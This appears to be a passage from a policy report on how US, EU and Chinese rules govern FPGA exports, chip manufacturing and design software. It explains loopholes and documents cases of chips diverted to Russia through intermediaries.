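Matching an H100 would take fewer FPGAs if they had AI engines. AMD rated its V70 card, which has them, at 404 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so on paper five match an H100. But AMD has discontinued the V70, and most of its speed comes from the AI engines rather than the reconfigurable logic.

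A Chinese buyer would need a licence for the V80 anyway, because the combined data rate of 68 of its transceivers is more than four times the limit in 3A001.a.7. Small FPGA boards are easier to obtain. *TeLLMe v2* (2025) gives the price of AMD's KV260 as $248, against more than $10,000 for the large cards. But on the Pynq-Z2, another small board, a model with 1.1 billion weights generated only 0.58 tokens a second, according to *Pushing up to the Limit of Memory Bandwidth and Capacity Utilization* (2025).

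### Where FPGAs compete

FPGAs work best when data arrives continuously and results are needed too soon to process the data in batches. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) tests a small neural network for particle physics on an Alveo U250 card and calculates a theoretical rate of 11.1 million results a second, or one every 90 nanoseconds.

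In radars and drones, an FPGA can take data straight from a camera or antenna, filter it and run it through a small neural network on the same chip, with a nearly constant delay. These models are small enough that the FPGA's limited computing power matters less. FPGAs are not the only option, as the Nvidia module recovered from a Russian cruise missile shows.

### Testing new AI chips before manufacture

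FPGAs may matter most to a country's AI industry as tools for designing other chips. A design team can load a planned chip's circuits onto one or more large FPGAs and test them before paying a factory to make the chip. The prototype runs much more slowly than the finished chip but far faster than a software simulation. If starting an operating system takes 10 billion clock cycles, a prototype at 20 megahertz needs about eight minutes, while a simulation at 1,000 cycles a second needs almost four months. (These speeds are illustrative.)

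AMD (2023) introduced the VP1902 for prototyping chip designs. It has 18.5 million logic cells, twice as many as AMD's previous largest FPGA, the VU19P. AMD said that AI is one reason chip designs are becoming more complex, and that prototypes let programmers start writing software well before the design goes to the factory. For a new AI chip, this early start may be as valuable as finding faults, because a chip without good software attracts few customers.

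The prototyping company S2C sells the *Prodigy S8-100 Logic System*, which uses up to four VP1902 FPGAs. S2C lists the capacity of each FPGA as 100 million gates. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, or very roughly 20 billion gates, so a full copy would need about 200 of these FPGAs. Designers rarely need a full copy, because an AI chip consists largely of identical cores and much of the rest is memory. They can test a few cores and the connections between them on a handful of FPGAs.

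Chinese chip designers use these tools. According to S2C (2023), the Beijing Institute of Open Source Chip adopted a VU19P system to develop XiangShan, a general-purpose processor. The same method works for AI chips. *Efficient Kernel Mapping and Comprehensive System Evaluation of LLM Acceleration* (2025) measures an AI accelerator on an FPGA and uses the results to estimate its performance as a custom 28-nanometre chip.

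A country that can't buy foreign AI chips has to design its own, and its factories may already have trouble making enough of them. A design error that reaches production wastes months and scarce factory capacity. FPGAs help to catch such errors before production, and a team might use the same ten for several designs and end up with a chip that a factory makes by the hundred thousand. Limiting the country's total computing power would hardly affect such a small purchase.

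The limits on connections in 3A001.a.7 are better suited to restricting the use of FPGAs to prototype chips. A design spread over several FPGAs needs many connections between them, so the best FPGAs for prototyping are among the most likely to exceed those limits. Chinese teams could still use FPGAs they already own or smaller Chinese-made ones, but dividing a design among more chips makes the prototype slower and harder to build.

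## Rules based on the buyer, the use and the destination

An FPGA that falls below every technical limit can still need a US licence because of who wants to buy it, what they will use it for or where it is going. These rules matter most for cheap, old chips like the ones investigators have found in Russian missiles.

A small FPGA with 250 inputs/outputs, no fast transceivers and an ordinary temperature rating comes under 3A991, the lower tier of the control list. A smaller version with 150 inputs/outputs is EAR99, which means it is not on the list. The difference matters for sales to the Chinese military, but most buyers can ignore it.

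### Military buyers and military uses

Section 744.21 of the EAR requires a licence for certain goods if the exporter knows that they are for a military use or a military buyer in China, Burma, Cambodia, Nicaragua or Venezuela. These goods, listed in eCFR's *Part 744—Control Policy*, include those classified as 3A991 but not those designated EAR99. For military uses and buyers in Russia and Belarus, the section covers everything subject to the EAR.

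Military buyers include the armed forces, the national police and government intelligence agencies, as well as anyone whose work is meant to support military uses, such as a private company that repairs army radios. A purely commercial factory would not count, but it would still need a licence for FPGAs it planned to build into a military radio.

Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer this awareness if a seller deliberately avoids finding out. BIS publishes a list of military end users, but it is incomplete, so a Chinese company's absence from it is little evidence that the company is not a military end user. For Chinese military companies outside the five countries, such as a branch in Germany, the section applies only if BIS has named them.

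The original 2007 rule covered military uses in China but not military buyers. In 2014, BIS extended it to military uses and buyers in Russia and Venezuela. BIS's *Expansion of Export, Reexport, and Transfer (in-Country) Controls for Military End Use* (2020) added Chinese military buyers and 17 product classifications, including 3A991. Until this expansion took effect on 29 June 2020, the rule did not stop a seller from supplying a 3A991 FPGA for a Chinese military radio.

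The 2020 rule also widened the definition of a military use. The definition now covers items that contribute to any one of several activities, such as operating, installing or repairing military equipment. BIS cited China's "widespread civil-military integration" as a reason for exporters to check their customers more carefully.

Before 2020, exporters did not have to file electronic export information for many shipments worth less than $2,500 if no licence was required. A shipment of ten of the $227 FPGAs used in the Azart radio would have been below that limit. Since 2020, exporters have had to file for shipments of any value to China, Russia and Venezuela, with few exemptions, and give the correct ECCN.

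BIS reviews applications for the five countries with a presumption of denial. Under the earlier rule it received only two or three applications a year, which it attributed to the likelihood of refusal. The licence requirement is therefore close to a ban when the seller knows that a sale is military, but it is much less effective when the buyer convincingly claims a civilian use.

BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed revising these rules and adding a category of "military-support" end users. The July 2026 text of section 744.21 does not include that category.

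### Intelligence agencies, missiles and supercomputers

Other sections of the EAR cover some military sales that section 744.21 does not cover. Section 744.22 requires a licence for any item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 goods, if the exporter knows that the item is for a military intelligence agency in China, Russia or several other countries. The agencies listed in the eCFR include the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department and Russia's GRU.

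Section 744.3 applies to missiles and drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres in a group of countries that includes China. It covers every item subject to the EAR and allows no licence exceptions. An EAR99 FPGA needs a licence if the seller knows that it is for a Chinese cruise missile. The same chip for an army truck's radio might not need one, unless the buyer is on the Entity List.

Section 744.23 covers computing and chipmaking. A 3A991 FPGA needs a licence if it is for a supercomputer in China, Macau or another Country Group D:5 destination, or for a Chinese company developing certain chipmaking machines. Neither requirement applies to an EAR99 FPGA. However, an FPGA, even the 150-connection version, needs a licence if the seller knows that a factory in China that makes advanced chips will use it to develop or produce chips.

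### The Entity List

The rules above require the seller to judge what a buyer does, but for organisations on the Entity List, BIS has already made that judgement. The Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, sometimes with the Treasury, decide which organisations to add. The licence requirement for listed organisations often extends to EAR99 goods, and almost no licence exceptions apply.

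The licence requirement applies even if the listed organisation is only an intermediary. If a listed trader in Hong Kong buys FPGAs for an unlisted factory, the American seller still needs a licence. BIS can also list an address without naming a company, for instance when several listed companies share it. Any other company using that address faces the same restrictions.

Most of the organisations named in BIS's *Commerce Adds 49 Entities To The Entity List* (2023) were in China, but others were in Germany, Finland, Estonia and Britain. BIS added them to the list because they had supplied US-origin chips to buyers connected with the Russian defence sector. A seller therefore has to check customers in friendly countries too.

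The list needs regular additions because a listed company can trade through a new company. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's review, counts 143 additions in 2025 and none in the first half of 2026.

BIS also keeps an Unverified List of buyers whose reliability it could not check, perhaps because inspectors couldn't find the company or the local government didn't cooperate. Before sending these buyers goods that need no licence, the exporter must get a signed statement from them that names the end use and promises to allow inspections.

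### The Affiliates Rule

BIS has traditionally applied the Entity List only to the organisations named on it. A legally separate subsidiary of a listed company could buy American goods, as long as it was not on the list itself and was not buying them for its parent.

The Affiliates Rule, which BIS published on 30 September 2025, extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed organisations together held at least 50%. If one listed company owned 30% of a chip distributor and another owned 20%, the rule covered the distributor. It also applied through chains of ownership. If a listed company owned half of a second company, which owned half of a third, the rule covered the third even though the listed company's indirect share of it was only 25%.

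An affiliate with several listed owners was subject to the strictest restrictions that applied to any of them. A seller that knew a listed organisation owned part of a customer had to establish how large the stake was or apply for a licence. The rule also covered affiliates of companies on the military end-user list and of some people and companies under US financial sanctions.

In November 2025, during trade negotiations with China, BIS suspended the rule for a year. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but that day BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) took effect and extended it until 10 January 2027. The rule will then return automatically unless BIS acts again.

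The two-month delay was part of a wider bargain. In September, The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) reported that China and the US would extend their trade truce by two months. The truce had been due to expire on 10 November, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). Fitzgerald's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026) reported that China also extended its own pause on rare earth export restrictions.

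In July 2026, the eCFR still showed the ownership wording as if it were in force, so an exporter who read only that text could have refused a lawful sale.

The rule would make it harder for a listed company to keep buying through subsidiaries, but the company could avoid it fairly easily by reducing its stake in a subsidiary to 49% or having someone else hold the shares. Honest sellers would have to investigate who owns their customers, which can be difficult in China.

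If the rule does return, it will probably stop more careless evasion than determined evasion.

### Russia and Belarus

The eCFR's *Sanctions against Russia and Belarus* requires a licence to send any item with an ECCN to either country, regardless of the buyer or use. The requirement therefore covers the 3A991 FPGA even if it is for a school.

The EAR99 version has no ECCN, so BIS controls it through lists of customs codes. In 2024 BIS added 522 codes to these lists, which extended the controls to every product in 18 more chapters of the customs schedule. One aim was to stop exporters from evading the controls by declaring goods under the wrong code.

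BIS applies a "policy of denial" to nearly all licence applications. It considers a few kinds case by case, including those for flight safety, humanitarian needs and civil telecoms work by companies from allied countries. The licence exceptions cover items such as journalists' equipment and some consumer devices. None would allow a distributor to sell loose FPGAs to a Russian dealer.

### Chips made outside the United States

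All these rules apply only to items subject to the EAR. An FPGA that TSMC makes in Taiwan and a distributor ships directly to China may not be subject to the EAR. The foreign direct product rule can cover the chip if either the chip or the factory's main equipment is the direct product of specified American technology or software, as is common for equipment in chipmaking.

The rule has several versions. The general national-security version covers only goods that would themselves be controlled for national security, such as a 3A001.a.7 FPGA. It doesn't cover a 3A991 chip, so a low-end FPGA made in Taiwan could reach a Chinese military buyer without breaking section 744.21, unless another version applied or the chip had enough controlled American content.

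The version for Russia and Belarus is much broader. It uses a list of customs codes, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 746*, that includes all the main codes for integrated circuits. A Chinese factory that makes even a simple chip with American equipment may therefore need a US licence to send it to Russia. Countries with comparable controls of their own on Russia are largely exempt. A similar rule for Iran uses the same list of customs codes.

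Other versions of the rule apply to sales to particular buyers. Miller & Chevalier describe a June 2026 case against the German company Bosch, whose subsidiaries supplied sensors and software to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. The subsidiaries made the goods in Germany, but with equipment and microcontrollers derived from US technology or software. Bosch needed US licences because it knew that Huawei or its affiliates would receive the goods.

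### The Common High Priority List

The United States, the EU, Japan and Britain have agreed on a list of 50 kinds of goods that Russia seeks for its weapons. BIS's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024) identifies them by six-digit customs codes and divides them into four tiers. Tier 1 contains four codes for integrated circuits, which Russia needs for precision-guided weapons but largely can't make. Tier 2 contains other electronics that Russia may be able to make but prefers to import. Tiers 3 and 4 include simpler components, bearings and machine tools.

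FPGAs are in Tier 1. The American export schedule gives them their own ten-digit code, 8542.31.00.60, according to Base's *Schedule B 8542.31.00.60*, and the first six digits match the Tier 1 code for processors and controllers. An FPGA declared under 8542.39, as an "other" integrated circuit, would still be in Tier 1.

The list of high priority items is mainly a warning to exporters and banks. However, every item on it also needs a licence for export to Russia or Belarus, according to Thompson Hine's *U.S., UK and EU Announce Updated List of Controlled High Priority Items* (2023). The list in the foreign direct product rule contains all 50 codes on the high priority list, plus three for engines and engine parts.

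A customs code is much less precise than an ECCN because it identifies the type of product but not its performance. Code 8542.31 covers both a cheap microcontroller for a washing machine and a large FPGA. BIS notes that the 50 codes include EAR99 goods as well as items under 3A991, 3A001 and 3A090, the entry for AI chips. The codes would be a poor way to control sales to China, where the United States wants to allow most chips and stop a few.

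Customs codes cover broad categories of chips, but this matters less for Russia, where the aim is to stop nearly all of them. Exporters around the world also write these codes on customs declarations, so officials can compare trade between countries that have never used ECCNs. However, only the first six digits are standard across countries. A sudden rise in shipments from Turkey to Russia under code 8542.31 would be suspicious, but it wouldn't reveal how many of the chips were FPGAs.

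### The EU's ban and its re-export clause

The EU's main sanctions on trade with Russia, in Regulation 833/2014, ban exports of dual-use items and a long list of other technology, including ordinary integrated circuits. The ban therefore covers both versions of the example FPGA. Respectus' *List of Common High Priority Items* shows that the EU uses the same 50 codes and four tiers as the United States.

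EU law binds European companies and anyone doing business in the EU, but it generally doesn't apply to a chip after a foreign buyer has taken it out of the EU. If a German distributor sells FPGAs to a dealer in Turkey, the dealer can send them to Russia without breaking EU law. US law, by contrast, applies to a US-origin chip wherever it goes.

The EU has tried to fill this gap with contracts. Since March 2024, Article 12g of the regulation has required exporters of high-priority goods and some other sensitive items to forbid their customers from re-exporting them to Russia. The contract must include adequate remedies for a breach, and the exporter must report any breach to its national authority. Sales to a group of partner countries, including the United States, Japan and Britain, are exempt.

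The clause gives an honest exporter a reason to ask questions and a way to punish a customer who breaks it, but it binds only the customer who signed it. If the Turkish dealer sells the chips to a second dealer, the German company has no contract with that dealer and may never learn where the chips went.

The American equivalent is only advisory, presumably because US law already forbids the re-export. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *New BIS Best Practice for Preventing Diversion to Russia* (2023) describes BIS guidance on getting signed certificates from customers outside the coalition of countries with similar controls.

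### One chip, four buyers

Suppose the distributor in California receives four orders for the small FPGA. None of the buyers is on a restricted list, and the distributor has no reason to doubt what they say.

| Buyer | 250 inputs/outputs (3A991) | 150 inputs/outputs (EAR99) |
|---|---|---|
| German telecoms firm | No licence | No licence |
| Chinese university, for civilian teaching | No licence | No licence |
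| Chinese military institute, for a radio | Licence; presumption of denial | No licence |
| Russian electronics shop | Licence; policy of denial | Licence; policy of denial |

The sale to the German firm is simple unless the firm plans to resell the chips. If it sells spare chips to the dealer in Turkey, it has to include the EU's re-export clause in the contract.

The Chinese university is the hardest case to judge. A teaching laboratory can receive the chip without a licence, but a team at the same university that is building a military radar can't receive the 3A991 version. Either version would probably need a licence if the university were on the Entity List, as Harbin Institute of Technology is. The distributor may also have to decide whether the university does enough defence work to count as a military buyer itself.

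The result for the military institute looks perverse because the Chinese army can buy the smaller chip without a licence. In practice, BIS has put many such institutes on the Entity List, and the missile and intelligence rules would cover some other sales. But an institute may hide its identity. According to Miller & Chevalier, the American software company Cadence sold chip-design tools to a customer called Central South CAD Center, an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology. BIS concluded that Cadence had reason to know this.

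A Russian shop cannot lawfully buy the chips from a German firm, even if it only wants to sell them to hobbyists. EU law bans the sale, and the firm would also need a US licence to send them.

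## Controls on who may own, design and manufacture the chips

The licence rules apply when someone ships a chip or transfers it to another buyer. Governments can also act earlier by blocking the sale of a chip company, limiting whose designs a factory may produce, or cutting off access to chip design software.

### The blocked sale of Lattice

In September 2017, President Trump blocked the $1.3 billion sale of Lattice, an American maker of small, low-power FPGAs, to Canyon Bridge, a private equity firm with Chinese funding. According to the law firm Akin Gump (2017), this was the fourth time a president had formally blocked a foreign purchase on national security grounds.

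The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, reviews such purchases. It can clear a deal, negotiate conditions that reduce the risk, or recommend that the president prohibit it.

The order, published by the White House (2017), names six purchasers. The company formed to merge with Lattice was registered in Delaware, so the buyer was formally American. Its backers were two more Delaware entities, a Cayman Islands company and a Hong Kong investor, whose parent was China Venture Capital Fund Corporation in mainland China. The order also prohibits any "substantially equivalent" deal by the purchasers' owners or subsidiaries, so the same investors could not try again through a new company.

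The Treasury gave four reasons, according to JD Supra:

- the possible transfer of Lattice's intellectual property to the buyer
- the Chinese government's role in supporting the deal
- the importance of a trustworthy chip supply chain to the US government
- the US government's own use of Lattice products

The president also had to find that other laws gave him no adequate way to deal with the threat. Export controls would have been a poor substitute because Lattice's small chips mostly fall below the 3A001 limits, so a Chinese owner could probably have received much of the technology behind them without a licence. An owner also decides which products to develop and which customers to supply first, and those decisions don't involve an export.

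Outsiders can't easily judge how serious the threat was, because the order cites "credible evidence" that the purchasers "might" act against US security but doesn't describe it. Lattice Semiconductor said it had offered the most comprehensive safeguards ever proposed for a foreign deal in the chip industry, and that the investment would have let it double its American jobs. The supply-chain reasons seem stronger than the intellectual property one, because Lattice's chips were not the most advanced and Chinese FPGA makers have grown without them. A government that uses a company's chips in its own equipment has good reason to care who owns the company, even if the chips are simple.

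### China's conditions on AMD and Xilinx

China also reviews mergers between foreign companies that do enough business there. AMD therefore needed Chinese approval to buy Xilinx, the largest FPGA maker. The regulator cleared the deal in January 2022, although it had found that the deal could restrict competition, according to Bloomberg's *China Approves AMD's $35 Billion Acquisition of Xilinx* (2022).

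AMD and Xilinx's *关于超威半导体公司收购赛灵思公司股权案的附加限制性条件承诺方案* (2022) lists the conditions the companies agreed to for their merger. They must keep supplying AMD's CPUs and GPUs, Xilinx's FPGAs and the related software to the Chinese market. They may not refuse, limit or delay supply to customers, and their prices, delivery times and service must be no worse than before the merger. They may not force customers to buy AMD processors and Xilinx FPGAs together. They must keep the FPGAs as flexible and programmable as before, and a neutral expert decides whether they have done so. AMD reports to the regulator every six months.

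The conditions last six years, until January 2028, after which AMD can apply for release from them.

These commitments contain no exception for export controls. If a Chinese telecoms company ordered a large FPGA that falls under 3A001.a.7 and BIS refused a licence, AMD would, on a literal reading, have to ship the chip in breach of US law or break its commitments to China.

The regulator could read the conditions less literally. The most capable FPGAs already needed a licence for China before the merger, so refusing to supply them on those grounds leaves the customer no worse off. This argument is weaker for later restrictions. The conditions also cover AMD's GPUs, and the United States began restricting AI chips nine months after China approved the deal.

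A conflict could also arise over a sale that needs no licence. If AMD suspects that a Chinese distributor will pass chips to a military buyer, US rules require it to investigate, and a cautious company might stop selling to that distributor. The distributor could then complain that AMD had limited or delayed supply. AMD would find its own decision to stop selling harder to defend than a formal refusal from BIS.

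China approved Nvidia's $7 billion purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment, in April 2020, with seven conditions. The public conditions included continued supply to Chinese customers on non-discriminatory terms. In September 2025, Chinese regulators announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had not complied, according to Chan's *Nvidia violated antimonopoly laws, China says*. Nvidia later said in regulatory filings that the findings concerned its compliance with US export controls, which had required it to supply less powerful products to China, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia agreed not to move key tech to US*.

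China has apparently treated compliance with US export controls as a possible breach of a merger condition, but it has not yet said what it will do in response. In November 2025, the White House announced that China would end its investigations of American chip companies, including antitrust cases (*President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations*, 2025). As of early December 2026, however, the regulator had not published its final findings on Nvidia. The Mellanox conditions also remain binding, although Nvidia has been able to apply for their removal since April 2026, so AMD may not be free of its own conditions in 2028.

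The conditions do not weaken US law, and AMD, which is headquartered in California, will almost certainly obey BIS first. But they let China punish AMD for obeying, or threaten to during trade negotiations with the US.

Such conditions may also affect where a company develops its technology. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, said in December 2026 that Nvidia, to win approval for Mellanox, had agreed not to move critical technology to the United States. The Jerusalem Post reports that he did not say which technology. China kept two of its seven conditions confidential, and it is not known whether this was one of them.

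### What a chip factory must presume

Most chip designers send their designs to a foundry, a company such as TSMC that manufactures other companies' chips. Another company may then package the chip, which means mounting the bare silicon die on a base with connections and sealing it. A foundry can therefore unknowingly make a restricted AI chip for a Chinese customer if the customer lies about the chip's performance.

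Until 2025, foundries had to rely mainly on warning signs, such as a chip having more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. BIS (2025) found this inadequate because some chips with fewer transistors also exceed the limits in 3A090, the entry for AI chips. Foundries also have trouble working out a chip's performance from its design file, and some contracts forbid them to try. A customer could also order a die just below the threshold and have a packager combine it with others into something much more powerful.

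BIS responded by reversing the burden of proof. Since January 2025, a foundry or packager has had to presume that certain chips come under 3A090.a and are meant for data centres, whatever the customer says. The original test worked as follows:

1. **The manufacturing process.** The presumption applies to logic chips made at the "16/14 nanometre node" or below, or with non-planar transistors. A chip made with an older, planar process is not affected.
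2. **The designer.** If BIS has approved the designer, or the designer counts as "authorised", the foundry can rely on the designer's own classification of the chip.
3. **The finished package.** For any other designer, the presumption falls away if the package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. Either the foundry has to package the chip itself, outside Macau and Country Group D:5, or an approved packager has to do it, and whichever company does so must vouch for the number.

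BIS chose the process and the transistor count because companies in the supply chain can check them. The foundry estimates the count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up the dies in the package. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the 2025 rule provided for the threshold to rise to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

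The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including AMD, Intel and Nvidia. The list of approved packagers had 24, including TSMC, Samsung and the American company Amkor. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China cannot join either list, because BIS thinks they could come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information.

Authorised designers are companies from Taiwan or a group of mostly allied countries, with no parent company in Macau or a D:5 country. They must give the foundry information about themselves and their chips, which the foundry reports to BIS every quarter. From the end of 2026, this status will be temporary. According to the Federal Register, designers must apply for full approval by 31 December 2026, and applicants can then count as authorised for 180 days.

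Altera, then still owned by Intel, was not on the first list of approved designers. Unless BIS has approved it separately, it has until the end of December to apply if it wants foundries to keep accepting its classifications of chips made with these processes. Lattice and Microchip face the same deadline.

### The November 2026 change

The third step left an opening for Chinese companies. A company in China could set up a chip design firm in Singapore, for example, order chips with 25 billion transistors each and have an approved packager confirm the transistor count.

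A transistor count is also only a rough guide to performance. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832, or 198 per billion transistors. A chip with the same ratio would reach the 4,800 limit with about 24 billion transistors, so a designer could stay below 30 billion and still exceed the limit. Such a chip would still be controlled under 3A090.a, because a count below 30 billion removes only the presumption that it is, but the foundry might not find out.

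BIS narrowed this opening in November 2026 for chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorised. Morrison Foerster say the remaining ways to overcome the presumption depend on where the designer is located and where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. In the Korean report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, 이 (2026) describes the change as a sharp cut to the approved-packager route, intended to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in third countries. Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies may also lose business, since they used this route to process orders from foreign designers quickly.

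### A very large FPGA under the test

The presumption is aimed at AI chips, but it can also affect FPGAs. When Xilinx announced the VU19P FPGA in 2019, it said the chip had 35 billion transistors. It has four dies in one package, and TSMC makes the dies with a 16-nanometre process, so the presumption applies.

AMD is an approved designer, so TSMC can accept its classification of the VU19P even though the chip has 35 billion transistors. By the method used earlier for the VU13P, the VU19P's 3,840 DSP slices give it a TPP of less than 200, about 4% of the 4,800 limit. AMD can therefore classify it as an ordinary high-end FPGA, which still needs a licence for export to China because of its connections.

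Suppose that a Chinese company designs an identical chip and orders it from TSMC. Because the company can't be an approved or authorised designer and the package has more than 30 billion transistors, TSMC must presume that the chip is a restricted AI chip and needs a licence to send it to China. The company could not overturn the presumption with its own calculation of the TPP, even an accurate one. The higher threshold for 2027 would not help either, because it requires fewer than 35 billion transistors and the chip has at least that many. The chip might already need a licence under 3A001.a.7 if the foreign direct product rule applied, but the presumption would also cover an equally large FPGA with few connections.

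Smaller FPGAs could much more easily stay below the original rule's threshold of 30 billion transistors. TSMC's 16-nanometre process fits roughly 29 million transistors into a square millimetre, so a 400-square-millimetre die has about 12 billion. Even the largest die that standard chipmaking equipment can print, about 858 square millimetres, would have only 25 billion. A 16-nanometre FPGA could therefore reach 30 billion only by combining several dies. On a 7-nanometre process with about 91 million transistors per square millimetre, a single 330-square-millimetre die would reach it.

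A Chinese designer could thus have ordered a single-die, 16-nanometre FPGA in Taiwan without a licence if TSMC or an approved packager packaged it. Since November 2026, a low transistor count may no longer be enough, because the designer's location and ownership also matter. A company on the Entity List would have needed a licence anyway.

The safest choice for a Chinese designer is an older process. Xilinx's Virtex-7 2000T, announced in 2011 and made on a planar 28-nanometre process, has 6.8 billion transistors and nearly 2 million logic cells, more than a fifth as many cells as the VU19P. A Chinese company could have a chip of that size made in Taiwan without triggering the presumption, though it would be slower and use more power than a newer one. Such a chip would be enough for many base stations and factory machines, and for much military electronics. The presumption therefore does more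 to limit the size and efficiency of China's FPGAs than to stop China from having capable ones.

### Cutting off design software

A modern chip has too many transistors to place by hand, so engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to turn a circuit description into a layout, check its timing and find errors. Three suppliers dominate the market: the American companies Synopsys and Cadence, and a business owned by Germany's Siemens that is based largely in the United States.

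In late May 2025, BIS sent the three companies letters requiring a licence to supply this software to China. The restriction covered commercial as well as military customers. BIS withdrew it on 2 July as part of a trade deal in which China agreed to ease restrictions on rare earth exports. The letters were separate from a narrower 2022 control on software for designing chips with the newest "gate-all-around" transistors.

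The ban lasted less than six weeks, and an advanced chip takes a year or more to design, so the episode is a poor guide to how much a lasting ban would hurt. Many customers already had the software installed and could presumably keep using it for a while. But EDA companies usually sell access for a limited period, after which the software stops working unless the customer gets a new electronic key. BIS clarified its controls on these keys in the December 2024 rule that added high-bandwidth memory to the control list. A long ban could therefore disable software that Chinese companies had bought lawfully years earlier.

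It would also push them towards Chinese suppliers such as Empyrean, whose products cover only part of the design process. The 2025 ban's bigger weakness was political, because China had something that American manufacturers needed at least as urgently, and BIS gave up the restriction in exchange for it.

### Configuration software

FPGAs depend on software again after they are manufactured. A GPU buyer can choose among many programming tools, but for most recent FPGAs, only the manufacturer's software can produce the bitstream, the file that configures the chip. AMD's software is Vivado and Altera's is Quartus. Other companies sell tools for the earlier steps, but the last steps require details of the chip's wires and switches that manufacturers don't fully publish.

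Governments can also restrict FPGAs by controlling access to the design software. If a smuggler gets a new AMD FPGA into China, the buyer still needs a version of AMD's Vivado software that supports it, and the largest chips require a paid licence. Withholding software and updates would most harm a buyer starting a new design on a new chip.

Restricting the design software would do little about the missiles described earlier. A factory that builds the same guidance computer every year can load the same bitstream into each chip without opening the software again. Software is also much easier to smuggle than hardware, and one copy can serve many engineers. Volunteers have worked out enough of the bitstream formats of some older Lattice and Xilinx chips to write free tools for them, although no equivalent exists for the newest and largest FPGAs.

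Chinese FPGA makers need EDA software to design their chips, and then have to write their own configuration software before anyone can use them. A customer who moves from AMD to a Chinese supplier has to learn new tools and adapt existing designs, so access to Vivado helps AMD keep its Chinese customers. If the United States cut off that access, those customers would have a strong reason to switch. AMD would also be in conflict with its merger conditions again, because it promised to supply China with the related software as well as the chips.

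## How restricted chips reach barred buyers

The licence rules rely on the seller knowing, or being able to find out, who will use a chip, which is reasonable to expect at the first sale but not after a few resales. In the cases that prosecutors and journalists have documented, restricted chips usually passed through several companies on their way to Russia or China, and the first sales often looked ordinary.

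### The chain from maker to end user

AMD and Altera sell directly to some large customers, but they sell many of their FPGAs through authorised distributors. Each distributor has a contract with the maker, and the maker can require customer checks and stop supplying a distributor that skips them. Distributors sell to equipment manufacturers, which build the chips into products, and to independent resellers, which have no contract with the maker and may sell to other resellers. An intermediary may then buy for someone whose name is not on the original order. The end user is whoever ultimately uses the chip.

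Each company in the supply chain knows most about the companies it deals with directly. The chipmaker may have a letter naming the final recipient, and perhaps a report of a visit to the premises, but a reseller two sales later may have only a purchase order and a delivery address. Once a board manufacturer has soldered an FPGA to a circuit board, the product has a different maker's name and part number, and a chipmaker such as AMD may have no record of who buys it.

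Manufacturers have no control over their chips after a general or national distributor sells them, but others, including banks, can still intervene. Distribution experts told The Insider that the distributor's sale is the only point at which anyone can catch a violation. But when one Russian buyer tried to pay in yuan for goods with no military connection, eight out of ten Chinese banks refused because they feared US sanctions. The Insider links the growing use of Uzbekistan and other post-Soviet countries to such difficulties on the older routes through China.

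An intermediary can look harmless. Finnish customs investigated a company in North Karelia that had worked in tourism and wood processing and had done no foreign trade before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to Odessa Journal. It then began trading chips, processors and connectors, worth nearly €2.7 million in all. Ukrinform's *Finland probing company suspected of selling sanctioned goods to Russia* reports that the company bought them in the United States, Europe and China and resold them to companies in the EU and Hong Kong. Some of the goods went directly to Russia, mainly across the land border. Investigators suspect that someone living in Russia ran the business, but a supplier would have seen only an order from an EU company.

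In Russia, the trade relies on people who already know the market. Official distributors lost that status after the invasion, and The Insider found that some of their former owners, directors and employees set up new companies and kept using their old contacts. Registering a company there costs about $300, so blacklisting an importer achieves little by itself. Arcbase Electronics, a Hong Kong exporter that works with a former AMD distributor, told The Insider that it still supplied Xilinx products to Russia and employed a "Russia manager". Someone in the supply chain usually knows where the chips are going but has no reason to tell the American manufacturer.

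The Insider found at least $216 million of Xilinx-branded products and $120 million of Altera-branded ones in customs data for Russia's imports in the first two years of the war.

### Boards shipped through Uzbekistan

In February 2023, the Russian company ID Solution imported circuit boards carrying the XCVU19P, the very large FPGA discussed earlier, which costs more than $80,000. The American company HiTech Global had made the boards, which reached Russia through Uzbekistan.

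The Insider found the same cargo weight on the declarations for the journey from the United States to Uzbekistan and from Uzbekistan to Russia. This is the best evidence that Uzbekistan was only a transit point, because it seems that some of the goods were not even repacked in Tashkent, let alone built into a product.

AMD told The Insider that it had suspended all sales to Russia immediately after the invasion and that it required its distributors and customers to follow export rules. It did not explain how the exporters had obtained the chips or what had happened to the customer checks. If AMD or a distributor supplied the FPGAs to HiTech Global, that first sale was ordinary, since the customer was an American board maker.

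The boards ended up with ID Solution, which had been one of HiTech Global's official distributors in Russia. The customs data show the route the boards took, but not what HiTech Global knew about its Uzbek customer. HiTech Global had not answered The Insider's questions by the time of publication.

ID Solution probably knew the rules, since Macro Group, HiTech Global's other official distributor in Russia, had discussed them publicly. In 2014, Macro Group's chairman complained that sanctions had stopped the company from supplying new families of Xilinx chips even for civilian projects. The Insider takes this as a sign that both companies knew they were breaking the law, although the chairman's statement is only indirect evidence about ID Solution.

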